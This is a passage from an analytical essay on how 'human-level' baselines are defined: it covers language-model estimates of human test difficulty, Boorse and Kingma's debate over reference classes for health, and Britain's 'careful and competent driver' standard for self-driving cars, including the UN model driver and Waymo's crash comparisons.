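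Romero and colleagues also compared the models' estimates for the world with the results of the people who took each test. They call the differences errors, but a correct estimate for the world should differ from the results of 15-year-olds at school. The differences are more useful for showing how far apart the models' estimates are. On PISA, DeepSeek v3.1's estimates differed from the students' results by 13 points on average and GPT-4.1's by 33, so the two models' estimates must have been at least 20 points apart on average. On TIMSS, the same calculation gives at least 36 points. If 60% of students answered a question correctly, a world estimate 13 points lower puts the question at level 0.33, and one 33 points lower puts it at 0.57. The choice of language model can therefore matter nearly as much as the choice between schoolchildren and the world did in the earlier example.

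The models also did much better for some countries than for others. For a group that included the United States, England, Australia and Ireland, their TIMSS estimates correlated at about 0.59 with the actual results. For a group that included Egypt, Morocco, Indonesia, Singapore, South Korea and Finland, the correlation was 0.02. Romero and colleagues argue that the method predictably gets worse as cultural distance from the models' training data grows. Finland fits this explanation poorly, and they suggest that the models may have been wrong about the order in which its schools teach topics. The failure is serious even if it is predictable, because most of the people the method has to extrapolate to live outside the English-speaking countries.

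*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) found a related weakness in GPT-5. When the model estimated how people in 90 societies would judge behaviour in 150 everyday scenarios, its estimates varied between societies only 49% as much as the survey averages did. The study covered norms rather than test scores, but a model that similarly underestimated how much test scores vary between societies would produce world estimates too close to those of the sample it started from.

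Romero and colleagues reply to the charge that it is circular to build a scale from human results and then measure humans with it. They say we could take the average length of a human foot as a unit and use it to measure feet and then other objects. This answers the charge well, but it doesn't address the use of AI to estimate the human results. Someone has to measure feet before their average length can become a unit, and for most of the world the scale relies on guesses from language models instead of measured results.

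Researchers could check the AI's estimates by testing people, so using AI this way isn't logically circular, but errors may favor the machine. A model that underestimates people makes questions look harder than they are, which makes its own correct answers look more exceptional. Language models also supplied both the ADeLe ratings and the estimated success rates, so the two might agree only because they reflect the same assumptions about what people find difficult. And since the tests and many of their results are public, the models may have memorized some results instead of inferring them.

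### Boorse and Kingma on normal function

Philosophers of medicine have been arguing about a similar choice since the 1970s. In *Health as a Theoretical Concept*, Boorse (1977) tried to define health without value judgements. In his account, a part of the body works normally if it contributes to survival and reproduction as efficiently as is statistically typical in a reference class. A disease is an internal state that makes some part less efficient than that. For example, the function of the eye's lens is to focus light on the retina, even though some people have cataracts, because the lens does this in most people.

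Boorse describes the normal organism one trait at a time, and he accepts that possibly no frog is a perfect specimen, since every frog is unusual in some respect. A majority standard is built the same way, so possibly no person meets all of it. That is harmless in a textbook description but a problem when the description is used as a pass mark.

Boorse's reference class is an age group of one sex of a species. He doesn't need a separate class for each blood group, because he can say that people typically have type A, B, AB or O. But differences of sex and age come in sets of traits that work together, so he treats each sex and age group as having a separate design. He adds that race might also have to count in some contexts.

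Kingma (2007), in *What is it to be healthy?*, objected that the choice of class decides who is healthy. A heavy drinker with a damaged liver is normal compared with other heavy drinkers. Boorse can't reject heavy drinkers as a class for being ill, because he is trying to define illness. He requires "a natural class of organisms of uniform functional design", but Kingma finds that none of these requirements excludes the wrong groups. Diseases occur in nature, people with a genetic syndrome can be very uniform, and Huntington's disease is as much a product of the genes as being male is.

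Kingma then imagines a rival theory that matches Boorse's but also uses sexual orientation to sort people into reference classes. Boorse's theory counts homosexuality as a disease because it interferes with typical reproductive function, though he denies that this makes it bad or in need of treatment. The rival theory counts it as normal. The two theories agree on every biological fact, so those facts can't show which is right. Kingma concludes that Boorse's theory is value-free once somebody has chosen the reference classes, but that choosing them is a value judgement.

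Jakub Wiśniewski proposed a value-free rule for choosing reference groups. A group qualifies if its shared features don't reduce its members' chances of surviving and reproducing below the species average. Kingma (2012), in *On Elselijn Kingma's What Is It to Be Healthy?*, replied that in nearly all societies men die younger than women, so men might not qualify under this rule.

Kingma had anticipated a defence that Boorse had used against another objection. Choosing wood over concrete for a house involves values, he had written, but this doesn't make "wood" and "concrete" value-laden concepts. Similarly, medicine could have studied something other than health, but that doesn't make health a matter of values. When Boorse replied to Kingma in 2014, he said that he was analysing the concept doctors already use, and that rival concepts "exist only in the minds of philosophers". *Osteoporosis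 and risk of fracture* (Binney, 2022) quotes this reply and offers a counterexample from medicine.

Doctors diagnose osteoporosis in older women by comparing them with young women rather than women their own age. The threshold is a bone density 2.5 standard deviations below the young adult average. If women of 75 vary as much as young women but average 1.5 standard deviations lower, 16% of them have osteoporosis by this rule, but 0.6% would if doctors compared them with their own age group instead. Doctors chose the younger comparison because it helps predict fractures, and they use young women as the standard for older men too. Boorse knew about the example and suggested that old age might not be a separate stage of human life, though he admitted that this would make menopause a disease.

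*Health as a Secondary Property* takes a position between the two, accepting that Boorse's classes have no objective justification but denying that this makes them value-laden. A choice can be arbitrary without expressing any view about what is good, as with Romero's choice of ten as the starting base. Choosing whose abilities count as human is harder to defend in this way, because it can remove a group's strengths or weaknesses from the result.

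Boorse's reply works less well for "human-level" than for health. He could point to an established medical practice, whereas AI researchers have never agreed on which humans they mean. The definition of osteoporosis is a more useful precedent, because doctors chose a reference class for a stated purpose and others can check how well that choice predicts fractures. Testers could choose skilled workers if they want to predict the effect on jobs, or the general public if they want to know which tasks a machine does better than most of its users. Their choice would reflect what they care about, but others could check whether it served its purpose.

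### What a conventional scale can measure

Romero and colleagues think the exact choice of population isn't very important if people use it only to set the units. They compare these units to the metre and the degree Celsius, and cite *Inventing Temperature*, the philosopher Hasok Chang's history of thermometry. Once the scale exists, testers can place any group, such as educated teenagers, on it and compare a machine with that group.

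In the 1790s, French scientists intended the metre to be one ten-millionth of the distance from the North Pole to the equator. They got the shape of the Earth slightly wrong, and the metre came out about a fifth of a millimetre too short. This did little harm, because everyone could copy the same metal bar. Similarly, if researchers got the world's success rates wrong but fixed the level of each question and stopped revising it, they could still compare machines and groups of people by the questions each could answer. But they could no longer say that one person in a hundred can answer a level-2 question, and such statements are the main reason for having a human scale.

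Temperature also required an instrument that people could trust between the fixed points. Thermometers filled with mercury, alcohol and air can all read 0 in freezing water and 100 in boiling water, yet disagree in between. Nobody could check them against the true temperature, because measuring it required a thermometer. In the 1840s, the French physicist Victor Regnault tested whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another when he made them differently. Mercury thermometers disagreed if they were made of different kinds of glass, while air thermometers agreed well even when he changed the density of the air. He could therefore reject a poor instrument without knowing the true temperature.

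A scale of human difficulty is useful for machines only if they tend to do worse on the questions that people find harder. Romero and colleagues cite evidence that they do on simple tasks such as addition and anagrams, but GPT-4's trouble with missing letters shows there are exceptions.

Researchers could apply Regnault's test to the language models that estimate human results by checking whether different models place the same question at nearly the same level. At present they don't, as DeepSeek's and GPT-4.1's estimates for PISA show. Even models that agreed might share the same errors. To rule that out, researchers would have to give at least some of the questions to people the existing tests have missed, such as adults in Egypt or Indonesia who left school early.

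## The careful and competent driver, a human standard written into law

Researchers can publish a human baseline and leave others to argue about whom it represents. A government that licenses driverless cars has to settle that question before it can decide whether to allow a car on the road. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". No one tested a group of such drivers to measure their safety. The standard is normative, meaning that it describes how people ought to drive, whereas the human baselines for Atari, ImageNet and ARC-AGI are statistical summaries of what people did.

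### From careless driving to driverless cars

The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* describes "careful and competent" as the legal benchmark for human driving. Under the Road Traffic Act 1988, as amended, a person drives carelessly if their driving falls below the standard expected of "a competent and careful driver", and dangerously if it falls far below that standard and the danger would have been obvious to such a driver. Courts consider the circumstances, including anything the driver knew, but make no allowance for inexperience. In *McCrone v Riding*, a 1938 case about a learner, the Lord Chief Justice called the standard "impersonal and universal".

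Drivers can't defend themselves by showing that most people drive the same way. If most drivers on a road follow the car in front too closely, most of them are careless, even though a standard based on what the majority does would treat their behaviour as normal.

The UK government (2022) proposed applying this standard to self-driving vehicles, and said the standard was safer than the average human driver. Of the respondents, 56% were in favour and 39% against. Some opponents wanted a more ambitious standard, while others doubted that machines could meet this one. The government kept the standard in its response to the *Self-driving vehicle safety ambition consultation*.

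The average driver is less safe than a careful and competent one because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Suppose that sober, attentive drivers cover 90% of all miles and have one crash per million miles, while the others cover 10% and have ten crashes per million miles. The average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10, or 1.9 crashes per million miles. A machine that has 1.3 crashes per million miles would crash almost a third less often than the average, but still 30% more often than the sober, attentive drivers.

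### The consultation of June 2026

The Act leaves the details to a "statement of safety principles", which the Transport Secretary must consider when deciding whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The government published a draft on 17 June 2026 in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026). It had several alternatives to choose from. The Law Commissions of England and Wales and of Scotland, which reviewed the law before the Act, had consulted on three standards:

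- as safe as a competent and careful human driver
- as safe as a human driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault
- safer overall than the average human driver

Everyone who responded to the Law Commissions wanted automated vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about how much safer. One option was to require the vehicles to be as safe as a human driver who causes no accidents. How strict that standard is depends on the period, because most drivers cause no accident in a given year, but far fewer go fifty years without causing one.

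The government asked again in 2025 and received 80 responses, 65 of them from organisations, which it summarised in a separate document, also called *Automated vehicles* (2026). Some respondents argued that any comparison with human drivers was unambitious, because people expect far more of machines, as they do of railways and airlines. Others said that nobody had a practical method for making the comparison on a large scale. They suggested checking the quality of a vehicle's engineering first and comparing the vehicle with human drivers once there was enough data.

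The Department for Transport rejected a standard higher than careful and competent because nobody had defined one. Respondents who described better driving mostly listed the same behaviours as for a careful and competent driver. The Department also expected a higher standard to make British rules inconsistent with the UN's, which would delay the vehicles and any reduction in deaths they might bring.

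The draft instead describes the careful and competent driver through five groups of behaviours: controlling the vehicle, dealing with hazards, obeying traffic rules, interacting with other road users and adapting to conditions. These groups, and some concerns specific to machines, became ten principles.

| Draft principle for self-driving vehicles | What an assessor would have to establish |
|---|---|
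| 1. Follow traffic laws and the Highway Code | Whether the car broke a written rule |
| 2. Maintain control | Whether it stayed stable, even in unexpected events |
| 3. Predict, detect and respond to hazards | Whether it acted in time |
| 4. Adapt to road and weather conditions | Whether its speed and distances were suitable |
| 5. Behave predictably | Whether other people could tell what it would do |
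| 6. Improve road safety for all | Whether any group bore a disproportionate increase in risk |
| 7. Interact safely with all road users | Whether it was considerate towards those most at risk |
| 8. Interact safely with emergency services | Whether it responded properly to their instructions |
| 9. Stay within its design limits | Whether it recognised those limits and had a safe response |
| 10. Suit the territory | Whether the car, and any human data used for comparison, fit British roads |

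The first principle comes closest to having fixed right answers. The seventh is more like Collins's example of greeting a colleague, because what counts as considerate depends on the situation and local custom. In *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport*, an article on their law firm's response, Clinch and Chamberlayne object that being "considerate around" vulnerable people sounds weaker than the careful and competent standard.

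Only the tenth principle in the draft specifies a reference population. Under it, any human data should come from comparable places and circumstances, and should represent British drivers "who are unimpaired, not distracted and follow traffic rules". This rules out much ordinary driving, since government speed surveys regularly find more than two-fifths of cars exceeding 30 mph limits when traffic is flowing freely. It also makes a crash rate hard to calculate, because police may record that a driver in a crash was drunk or on the phone, but nobody records how many miles people drive sober, attentive and within the law.

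### How officials would judge compliance

Before a vehicle goes on sale, its developer could provide evidence from simulations, test tracks and public roads. The agency that runs Britain's driving tests has worked with the vehicle approval agency to adapt the examiners' assessment framework to machines. The agencies plan to use it first on applications for commercial pilot schemes. According to the Department for Transport, the Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more specific definition of a careful and competent driver for motorway lane-keeping systems. The driver would be someone good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. This definition at least identifies a group of people whom researchers could test.

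Someone who drives well in a forty-minute test will almost certainly also recognise a child in a pumpkin costume, but examiners can't assume this of a machine. The British framework will therefore need to cover situations that no examiner would think to test a person on.

The Department considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, or matching the safest few per cent of them. It decided against one because early fleets will be too small to produce reliable figures, police records are incomplete, safety varies between roads, and collision statistics become available only after the decision to authorise.

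The first of these reasons is very strong for deaths. If deaths occur independently at a rate of R per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is e^(−Rn). To show with 95% confidence that its rate is below R, a fleet would have to drive

n = −ln(0.05) / R ≈ 3 / R

miles without a death. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research institute RAND used this method in 2016 to arrive at 275 million miles for the United States. Britain has about one road death per 200 million vehicle miles, so it would take about 600 million miles. A hundred cars that each covered 50,000 miles a year would need 120 years. Evidence about injuries would accumulate much faster.

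After authorisation, the Transport Secretary must report every year on how the whole fleet performs. The report must cover the Act's second aim, that British roads should be safer than they would have been without the vehicles. This aim is statistical, and whether the vehicles achieve it depends on what they replace. A robotaxi that drives as safely as a careful person improves safety if its passengers would otherwise have driven home drunk, but perhaps not if they would have taken the train. The Department expects vehicles that meet the careful and competent standard to do enough to achieve both aims.

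The insurance brokers' association BIBA (2026) reports that the consultation closed on 9 September and that the government plans to put the final statement before Parliament in 2027. Industry groups broadly supported the draft but asked for more detail. In *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, techUK prefers behaviours to numerical targets and calls for further guidance. ITS UK wants clear definitions and objective metrics, according to its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026).

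Salisbury (2026) reports in *IMI calls for mandatory competence in automated vehicle safety rules* that MPs debated the rules on 25 November and that the transport minister, Justin Madders, confirmed monitoring would continue once vehicles were on the road. The Institute of the Motor Industry had pointed out that the draft sets no standard of competence for the people who repair the vehicles and recalibrate their sensors.

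### What 84 people thought the phrase meant

The government also paid for research into how the public understands the standard. The consultancies DG Cities and Reed Mobility ran six workshops, two each in Leicester, Stirling and the rural area around Acle in Norfolk, with drivers and non-drivers in separate groups. The 45 drivers and 39 non-drivers questioned an expert, looked at casualty figures, and sorted cards describing road incidents and kinds of safety evidence. They completed surveys before and after. The researchers did not intend the sample to represent the British public.

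The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) reports that before the workshops, 37.9% of 87 respondents thought "careful and competent" was a reasonable benchmark for automated vehicles, compared with 72.6% of 84 afterwards. The share who agreed that the standard could apply to both people and machines rose from about 55% to 89%.

Part of the change may reflect what the organisers told participants. They showed a graph of driving quality that ran from dangerous to careful and competent, with the average driver below the top. The researchers found that people accepted the standard only once they understood it was higher than average. So the 72.6% is evidence of support for the standard as the organisers explained it, and the 37.9% is a better guide to how people react to the words alone.

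Participants disagreed most about how many human drivers already meet the standard. Most drivers thought the majority of British drivers did, but no one in the group of urban non-drivers agreed. In Stirling, one non-driver put the share at 50%, which would make a careful and competent driver roughly an average one. Others in the group wanted the standard to match the top 5%. Casualty figures mostly reinforced what people already believed. Those who thought well of drivers found the number of deaths and serious injuries small for the amount of driving, while the others found it high.

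People also attached different meanings to the two words, and one driver in Stirling complained of "15 different opinions about what it means". Some rural drivers thought "careful" described attitude and "competent" described knowledge and following rules. Some preferred "competent" because it seemed easier to measure. Other participants wanted to add "considerate", "experienced" or "common sense". Rural groups were more concerned with blind bends, farm machinery and speed, and urban groups with pedestrians and cyclists.

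Most participants could easily list good driving behaviours, which is one reason the Department used behaviours in its draft. But when participants considered descriptions of actual incidents, they rarely accepted excuses and usually said that a careful and competent driver would have avoided the crash. If officials reasoned the same way, almost any collision would count as proof that a car had fallen below the standard.

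The researchers recommended making clear that only the very best drivers meet the standard. This reading is much stricter than the criminal law, which requires every driver to meet the standard every time they drive. The two are partly compatible because the law judges a piece of driving, not a person. Many people may drive carefully on 99 journeys out of 100, but only a few do so on all 100. A machine that always drove as well as most people do on a good day could therefore have a better record than nearly everyone, without doing anything an ordinary driver can't.

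Of the 84 survey participants, 35 said the evidence of safety they would trust most was independent certification or audits, and 16 chose real-world outcomes such as injuries. Only 11 chose a comparison with a careful and competent human driver. Participants wanted government bodies to do the checking and distrusted information from manufacturers.

### A competent driver with a reaction time

UN Regulation 157 specifies a competent driver's performance in numbers. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, at first only up to 60 km/h and since 2022 up to 130 km/h. These systems must not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. The regulation provides a simple model of a driver for deciding which collisions are preventable, with values taken largely from Japanese research.

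Suppose a slower car moves into the lane ahead. The model driver notices a risk once the other car has drifted more than 0.375 metres from the middle of its own lane. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The brakes then take 0.6 seconds to reach full force, which slows the car at 0.774 g, or about 7.6 metres per second every second.

If the driver is approaching the other car at 10 metres per second, the gap shrinks by 11.5 metres before braking starts, by 5.5 metres while the brakes build up, and by 3.9 metres under full braking. The model driver therefore needs a gap of about 21 metres. If the gap is 25 metres and an automated car crashes, it has failed, because the model driver would have stopped in time. But if the model driver took 1.5 seconds to start braking instead of 0.75, it would need 28.5 metres. The same crash would then count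 as unpreventable, and the automated car would pass.

Anyone who has these numbers can repeat the calculation, but other numbers would also be reasonable. The thinking distances in Britain's Highway Code imply a reaction time of about 0.67 seconds, compared with 1.15 seconds for the UN model's first two steps together. Since 2022 the regulation has also included a second model driver, which starts to brake gently as the danger grows. The two models will sometimes differ on which collisions count as preventable.

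The method works because a motorway presents only a few kinds of conflict, such as a car cutting in or braking sharply. A reaction time can't determine whether a car should wave a pedestrian across. The UN's broader draft regulation on automated driving therefore uses "competent and careful" only as a general concept. Manufacturers must support their claims with a structured safety case, an assessment of their test methods, and a system for managing safety and reporting problems. In June, the Department for Transport expected the regulation to come into force in early 2027 if adopted.

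### Waymo's comparison with human crash rates

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has driven enough miles to use a statistical standard. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco. Waymo calculates that they were in 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have been over the same distance. It also calculates that they were in 841 fewer crashes with any injury, a reduction of 82%, which works out to about 185 crashes instead of about 1,026.

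The reductions vary by type of crash. Waymo reported 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 82% fewer that injured cyclists over its first 56.7 million miles, to January 2025. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reports a 96% reduction in crashes at intersections.

The figure for serious injuries comes from very few crashes. *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles* (Alvarez, 2026) reports 45 fewer crashes up to March. If 45 is 94% of the human total, human drivers would have had about 48 serious crashes and Waymo had about three. When three rare events occur, a standard 95% interval for the expected number runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction could be anywhere from 82% to 99%, which is a very large improvement even at the low end.

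All of these percentages depend on the human crash rate, which nobody observes directly. Waymo has to report its crashes to a federal regulator, while the figures for people come mainly from police records, and many drivers never call the police. Waymo (2023) suggested counting only collisions that human drivers would normally report, which it called "one objective benchmark". Its cars had two such collisions in their first million miles. The alternative is to raise the human rate to account for unreported crashes. The regulator estimates that police records miss 32% of injury crashes and 60% of crashes that only damage property. Dividing recorded injury crashes by 0.68 raises the human rate by 47%. If Waymo's 82% reduction includes this correction in full, the reduction without it would be about 74%.

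The human crash rate also depends on which roads are counted. Suppose people have four injury crashes per million miles on city streets and one on motorways, and drive the same distance on each, for an average of 2.5. A robotaxi that stays on city streets and has two injury crashes per million miles has 20% fewer than this average, but 50% fewer than people on the same streets. Waymo's human figures cover only "surface streets", which exclude motorways.

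City streets differ too, and robotaxis spend more time than most cars in busy centres. The data files that Waymo (2025) describes therefore include a "dynamic benchmark", which weights human crash rates by where the robotaxis drive. If hᵢ is the human crash rate in area i and wᵢ is the share of Waymo's miles driven there, the benchmark is the sum of wᵢ × hᵢ over all areas.

Waymo (2026) also says it counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. This keeps its staff from excusing their own cars, but a crash in which another driver hits a robotaxi at a red light counts the same as one the robotaxi causes by running the light. Insurance claims depend more on fault. In a study of 25.3 million miles that the British consultation cites, Waymo's cars had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury than the overall driving population.

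### Waymo's attentive driver

The average in these comparisons includes drunk and distracted drivers, so in 2022 Waymo's researchers also built a model of a driver who is always sober and attentive. They called it NIEON, for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict". Unlike the UN's model driver, it has no fixed reaction time. Its reaction time depends on how quickly the situation becomes surprising, which the researchers estimated from recordings of real drivers. The modelled driver reacts faster to a car that suddenly swerves than to one that slowly drifts, because the swerve gives clear evidence of danger sooner.

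The researchers simulated fatal crashes that had happened in Arizona, putting this driver and Waymo's software each in the place of the road user who had to respond to someone else's mistake. The model driver avoided 62.5% of the collisions and reduced the risk of serious injury by 84%, while Waymo's software avoided 75% and reduced the risk by 93%. The Department for Transport thinks this "ideal human driver" may resemble a careful and competent driver under some definitions.

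NIEON is closer to the legal standard than a crash rate is, but it covers only part of that standard. It models a response to danger that has already appeared, whereas a careful driver may have slowed down earlier, on seeing a ball roll into the road. In one respect it is stricter than the law, because no real person is always looking in the right place. Waymo designed both NIEON and the automated driver that outperformed it.

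### Crash totals and construction zones

Critics say that comparisons based on totals hide differences between drivers and between conditions. The first objection carries less weight against Waymo because its cars have about 18% of the average driver's injury crashes. Careful drivers would have to crash less than a fifth as often as the average to do better. In the invented example of sober and drunk drivers, careful people crashed about half as often as the average. Careful people also get hit by careless ones, which limits how low their rate can go. Waymo's cars are probably safer than careful and competent drivers on the city streets where they operate, though the company's published totals don't compare the two directly.

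The objection about conditions is more serious. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars in the data travel only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped, and Tsipursky (2026), in *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules*, asks what robotaxis will do in exceptional situations. In November 2026, for example, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's cars from the state's motorways after several incidents, including one on 5 November in which three cars drove into a construction zone. According to LBC's *Transport Secretary discusses London trials of self-driving Waymo cars amid California ban*, Waymo had already recalled 3,900 cars in June over a software problem that could cause them to drive into construction zones.

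A careful and competent driver doesn't go past closure signs into an area where people are working. The cars therefore failed the normative standard, whether or not they hurt anyone. The 95% reduction in serious crashes may still be accurate, because a rare failure on motorways hardly affects totals from city streets. California's regulator could act before anyone had counted enough injuries to prove a danger. The federal government is also working on rules for how automated vehicles behave, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

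The case for outcome statistics is that driving behaviour matters mainly because it affects whether people get hurt. An examiner's view of good driving could be wrong for machines. A robotaxi that brakes sooner than any human would may seem overcautious to an examiner. Its early braking may save lives or cause the car behind to hit it, and only crash data can show which. A purely normative standard could also keep a machine off the road for mistakes no person would make, even if the machine would prevent most serious injuries.

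A regulator can judge a car's behaviour before the car has a record, then use outcomes to check that judgement. Britain plans to use both, in that order. The plan's weak point is that the draft gives officials no guidance for cases where the two conflict, as they do for Waymo in California.

### How objective the legal standard is

The standard is not yet reproducible. Two courts could watch the same recording and disagree about whether the driver was careful, and people in the workshops disagreed even about whether half of all drivers qualify or only one in twenty. The adapted driving test could improve on this if several examiners independently assessed the same journeys and the Department published how often they agreed beyond chance, as psychologists do with κ. The UN's model driver is already reproducible, but only for a few situations on motorways.

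Whether a car meets the standard also depends on how the standard is read. A car that drives a little better than the average person would pass if half of all drivers count as careful and competent, but fail if only the top 5% do. A car as far above average as Waymo's appear to be on city streets might pass on either reading, and the result would then depend more on which roads it was driven on.

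The standard also involves a value judgement, because what the law expects of a driver depends on how much risk people may impose on one another to get somewhere. The numerical alternatives require the same judgement. Including drunk drivers in the human average sets a lower standard for machines than excluding them, and, as in Kingma's argument about reference classes, crash records can't determine which choice is right. The UN's 0.75-second figure also separates acceptable crashes from unacceptable ones. In Britain, Parliament made the choice openly, and it will vote on the details.

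Courts have managed with an imprecise standard for decades because they apply it to one piece of driving at a time, after the event, when they know the weather, the road and what the driver could see. The Transport Secretary has to apply it in advance, to every journey a vehicle might make. Misjudging a vehicle could also affect many more people than misjudging one careless driver, because the minister may authorise thousands of cars that all make the same mistake.
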